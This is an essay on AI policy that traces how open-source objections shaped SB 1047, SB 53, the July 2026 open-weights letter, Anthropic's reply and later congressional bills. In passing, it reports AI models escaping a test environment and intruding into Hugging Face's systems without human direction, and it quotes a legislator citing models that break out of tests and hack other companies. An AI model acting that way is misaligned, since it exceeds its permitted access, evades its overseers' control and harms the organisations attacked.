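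Objections can also strengthen support for safety measures. If legislators drop a duty that volunteers could never meet, sceptics may accept the rest. Debate over open models makes companies say which rules they would accept, and the public can then check whether those rules protect the companies' sales.

### The Mozilla statement and SB 1047

On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Mozilla published a Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They accepted that people could abuse open models but argued that people could abuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. They rejected the idea that tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm.

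The statement did not oppose regulation and called for, among other things, helping regulators monitor large AI systems. It opposed the view that safety required a few companies to keep control, a view with influential supporters. OpenAI was advocating licences for powerful models in the same period, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The signatories and the advocates of licensing both said they wanted safe AI, but they disagreed about whether publishing model weights helped or hurt safety.

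That disagreement affected legislation in 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have faced new liability if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", and would have had to build in a way to shut a model down completely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

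The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to identify the customer, assess whether they planned to train one, and be able to cut them off. Critics worried about surveillance and the forced sharing of business information. Like hub policing, these duties fell on an intermediary, but they applied while a model was being trained and would not have made Hugging Face inspect uploads.

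Open-source developers objected most to the shutdown requirement, since nobody can switch off copies of a model on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill so that it covered only copies under the developer's control. Another amendment made anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result. The objections improved the bill, but the original developer could still be liable for harm involving a version that someone else had modified for less.

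After the amendments, Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Meta, Google and OpenAI still opposed it, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener joint comments about the risks to open-source development. Among prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it.

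The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, but did not mention open models. The open-source objections clearly divided people who cared about AI safety and gave large companies respectable allies. It is unknown whether Newsom would have signed the bill without those objections.

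### What changed with SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a new approach. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. Wiener drew on the group's report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, monitoring of cloud customers and liability for critical harms. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't cover a volunteer who adapts an image model.

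Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Some technology companies and trade groups still objected, mostly to having to follow different rules in different states. Open source was a much smaller part of the dispute than it had been a year earlier.

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS sees signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Together, these are the best evidence that narrowing a measure can broaden its support.

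The narrower law also does less, because a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework and following it, even if the framework is weak. The open-source objections, the companies' general opposition and Newsom's own doubts all pushed Wiener towards a milder bill.

### The July 2026 letter

The next big dispute began on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American systems on several tests. By 20 July, journalists were reporting that the Trump administration might revive its plan to ban Chinese models. On 22 July, the White House's chief technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly training a model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. Moonshot had already denied the accusation.

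Small companies responded first. On 22 July, nearly 200 startups in the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. They argued that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would raise their costs and entrench a few dominant American suppliers.

The larger companies' letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, followed on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes Microsoft as its shepherd. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, as Fortune (2026) reported. The number of signatories grew quickly:

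| Date | Signatories | Who was on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and others |
| 28 July | 77 | Google, OpenAI, GitHub and SpaceX had joined |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon had joined |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Anthropic was still absent |

The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies against unlawful copying through distillation, because developers routinely use the technique for legitimate purposes. The letter did not mention China directly, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that it appeared four days after the reports of a ban.

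The safety argument for open models is that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't detect, that publishing weights lets more people look for flaws and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's experience during the July intrusion seemed to support the last point.

The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A filter on tools that undress people in photographs would meet that standard. A rule against models that might help someone make a pathogen would meet it less easily, because the rule is meant to apply before anyone has demonstrated the harm.

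### Anthropic's reply

Google and OpenAI signed during the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer of closed models that had not signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that open weights are irrelevant to that danger because a state could train its most dangerous model in secret. He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. He accepted that open weights could make these dangers worse, but argued that stopping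 American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed three other measures:

- tighter controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed

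Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. But he disputed two of its claims about safety. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. These disagreements are the clearest public explanation for why Anthropic didn't sign.

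In Amodei's example from biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with materials that are easy to obtain, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if all went well. This is a good reply to anyone who generalises from computer security, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it. The example doesn't show how well any particular model would help an attacker, which Amodei wanted to determine by testing.

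Testing open and closed models by the same standard could still produce different results. Suppose a regulator blocks any model that completes more than 10% of a set of dangerous biology tasks, and an open model and a closed model each complete 60% without safeguards and 3% with them. The closed model passes because its developer keeps the safeguards in place. The open model also scores 3% on the day of release, but its score could return to nearly 60% once somebody publishes a version with the refusals removed. A regulator that took this into account would have to block the open model.

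These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the practical disagreement. Amodei could truthfully say he did not want to ban open models as a category, while developers of the most capable ones could reasonably expect the tests to stop some releases. He thought new training methods might make open models safer, which would narrow the disagreement. He also praised industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities.

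Kimi K3 shows another difficulty. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that British and American government institutes published a joint evaluation of the model on 23 July, which found its hacking abilities significantly below those of other leading models. Moonshot published the weights four days later. The governments tested the model before its release, but they would have had no obvious way to stop a Chinese company from releasing it if the result had been alarming.

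Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include China. If China refused, an American testing law could restrict a Chinese open model mainly through the American hubs and inference providers that offer it. He didn't ask for duties on those companies, but enforcing his proposal against foreign models might require such duties.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic makes its money from closed models, so critics saw its position as an attempt to hold back competitors. David Sacks was among them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In the Techdirt post *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) wrote that Anthropic only wanted to ban everything that made open-weight models good. He argued that distillation is a form of learning, not theft, and that restricting open models would leave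 developers around the world building on foreign ones.

Masnick's headline goes too far. Under the proposals Amodei praised, most models on Hugging Face would not need testing, and people could still modify and run them. But Amodei's measures would help his company, because chip controls and limits on distillation would slow Chinese rivals that sell similar services for much less.

On the other hand, he opposed a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic has also backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator to screen advanced models before release. Both would impose costs on Anthropic, though it could afford them more easily than a startup could.

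People who wanted strict safety laws became suspicious of Anthropic too. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft would make it even harder to block a dangerous model, and that the company's business interests seemed to have won. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

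The letter's signatories have money at stake as well. Nvidia sells the hardware people use to run open models, and Meta and Mistral publish them. The venture capital firms that signed invest in startups that can't afford the best closed models. Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything on this side either. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the closed-model leaders would gain most from a crackdown, yet two of them, Google and OpenAI, signed within days. But both also publish some open-weight models and had been criticized for their absence, so they may have given up little by signing.

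Each company's interests are a good reason to check its claims, but they aren't evidence of whether open models help attackers more than defenders. The dispute made those interests easier to see. Before July, a company could praise openness and safety in general terms, but after it Anthropic had publicly opposed a ban and supported compulsory tests, while the signatories had defended open release without taking a position on pre-release testing.

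### Opposing hosting rules and opposing safety rules

People who reject new duties on hubs may still accept duties on developers. Hugging Face, for instance, co-signed the 2023 position paper that accepted basic requirements for all foundation models on the European market. Anthropic wants compulsory tests for developers but has not called for a ban on hosting open models. The think tank CEPS (2026) goes further and wants the EU's AI Office to evaluate hacking capabilities itself. It also wants obligations for distribution platforms, naming GitHub and Hugging Face.

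In September 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that existing cyber laws were probably enough to govern AI, even after the July intrusion into his own company's systems (Bolt, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, 2026). This is the clearest case of a leading opponent of restrictions on open models also doubting the need for general AI legislation.

His argument works reasonably well when someone uses a model to break into a company's computers. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without permission, whether the intruder uses an open model, a closed one or no AI at all.

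The law fits the July intrusion less well. OpenAI's models escaped from a test, and no person appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face, so it is hard to say who had the necessary intent. A company in Hugging Face's position could sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done, and it might not win. Hacking laws also do nothing about models that help someone make a pathogen or fake nude images of a classmate.

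Delangue told TIME that Hugging Face could enforce community standards to prevent harmful models from proliferating. If he means that anti-hacking law and a hub's own moderation are enough together, his argument depends partly on how well the hub moderates. That argument is less convincing because Hugging Face was slow to remove the deepfake models that journalists reported and did not remove all of them.

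The opinion of one chief executive, Delangue, doesn't show that open-source developers in general oppose safety laws. Most of the image-model creators Kang and colleagues interviewed wanted platforms to act decisively against seriously harmful models. But Delangue has more influence than those creators, and legislators may take his position as the whole community's view.

### What the signatories did next

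If the July letter had weakened cooperation between developers, its signatories might have started refusing safety commitments. The White House's voluntary framework in August gave them a chance to do so. It lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios reported that the framework, which the White House did not plan to publish, explicitly imposes no restrictions on open models after release.

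That was close to what the signatories wanted, but the letter probably wasn't the main reason. An executive order signed on 2 June, more than seven weeks before the letter, had already set up a voluntary model-review programme and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Kratsios had also publicly defended open innovation two days before the letter. The administration's views already largely matched the companies' interests.

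Leaving out released open models could have given closed developers an excuse to withdraw, since they might reasonably ask why they should submit to a review when their cheapest rivals don't have to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

In early December, six leading companies that had signed an accord with the Trump administration took on more commitments. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, they are to announce how they will check that their models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies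 also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. All except Anthropic signed the July letter defending open weights, but that evidently didn't stop them from joining Anthropic in a safety agreement a few months later. Some of their employees had also supported safety measures in July, when Anthropic joined more than 1,100 AI workers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" the development of frontier AI. Anthropic joined the petition the day after Amodei's reply.

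This is good evidence that the dispute didn't break up the developers' coalition, but the commitments are a fairly easy test of its unity. The accord isn't binding (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and the first deadlines have yet to pass. A company can also hire an auditor and still publish its weights. Meta or Nvidia would find it much harder to accept an agreement to withhold the weights of any model that failed a test.

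The announced commitments don't cover hubs either. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, but safety audits of Nvidia's own models would not require anyone to check what users upload to the site.

### The bills in Congress

The political alliance also grew after July. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July, the day before the industry letter, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In September, Senate negotiators were seeking a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

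By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department:

| Bill | Who would test models | Government power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
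| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three bills has become law, and only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties. Even so, two of the three go well beyond the transparency rules in SB 53. Legislators proposed them after more than 270 companies and organisations had warned in a letter against restricting open models, so the letter clearly didn't deter Congress from pursuing frontier regulation.

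Other events probably affected support more than the open-source objections did. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a remarkable shift in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Support might have grown faster without the objections, but there is no sign that any legislator abandoned a bill because of them.

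The alliance did divide over a different issue, whether federal law should override state laws. Bullock called an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, the best framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state protections. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

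The current bills mainly regulate frontier model developers, and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues describes no duties for model hubs. The earlier draft separated model development from deepfakes more explicitly. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, it would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years but left them free to enforce deepfake laws. States could therefore have continued to act against nudification tools.

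A law can cover open models without regulating hubs. In the text of a 2025 Senate bill on Congress.wiki, a developer "deploys" an advanced system when it gives others access to it, including by releasing it as open source. The developer would have to meet the bill's requirements before publishing the weights, and Hugging Face would have no new duty to inspect them.

This approach works only before release. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the Secretary ordered a halt to an open-weight model that was already public, only hubs and inference providers could stop offering their copies.

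Legislators will therefore have to choose between leaving a gap and extending emergency orders to hosts. The objections could help them limit such orders. An order that named a specific model, expired soon and allowed quick court review would do much less damage to lawful work than a standing duty to find and remove dangerous models. These limits would fit the sponsors' plans, since they have promised targeted emergency powers and Jacobs' office says the bill will include due process.

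Objections can also lead legislators to avoid the subject. In September, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that what the government should do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention, even as AI safety dominated the news. If Congress regulates only the companies that are easiest to supervise, the alliance could win its vote and still leave out models that anyone can modify.

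Public opinion favours caution about AI in general. A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But these voters may never have heard of Hugging Face, and might support tests for frontier models while opposing limits on what hobbyists can share. Pollsters would have to ask about developers and hosts separately to learn whether the open-source objections change anyone's mind about safety laws.
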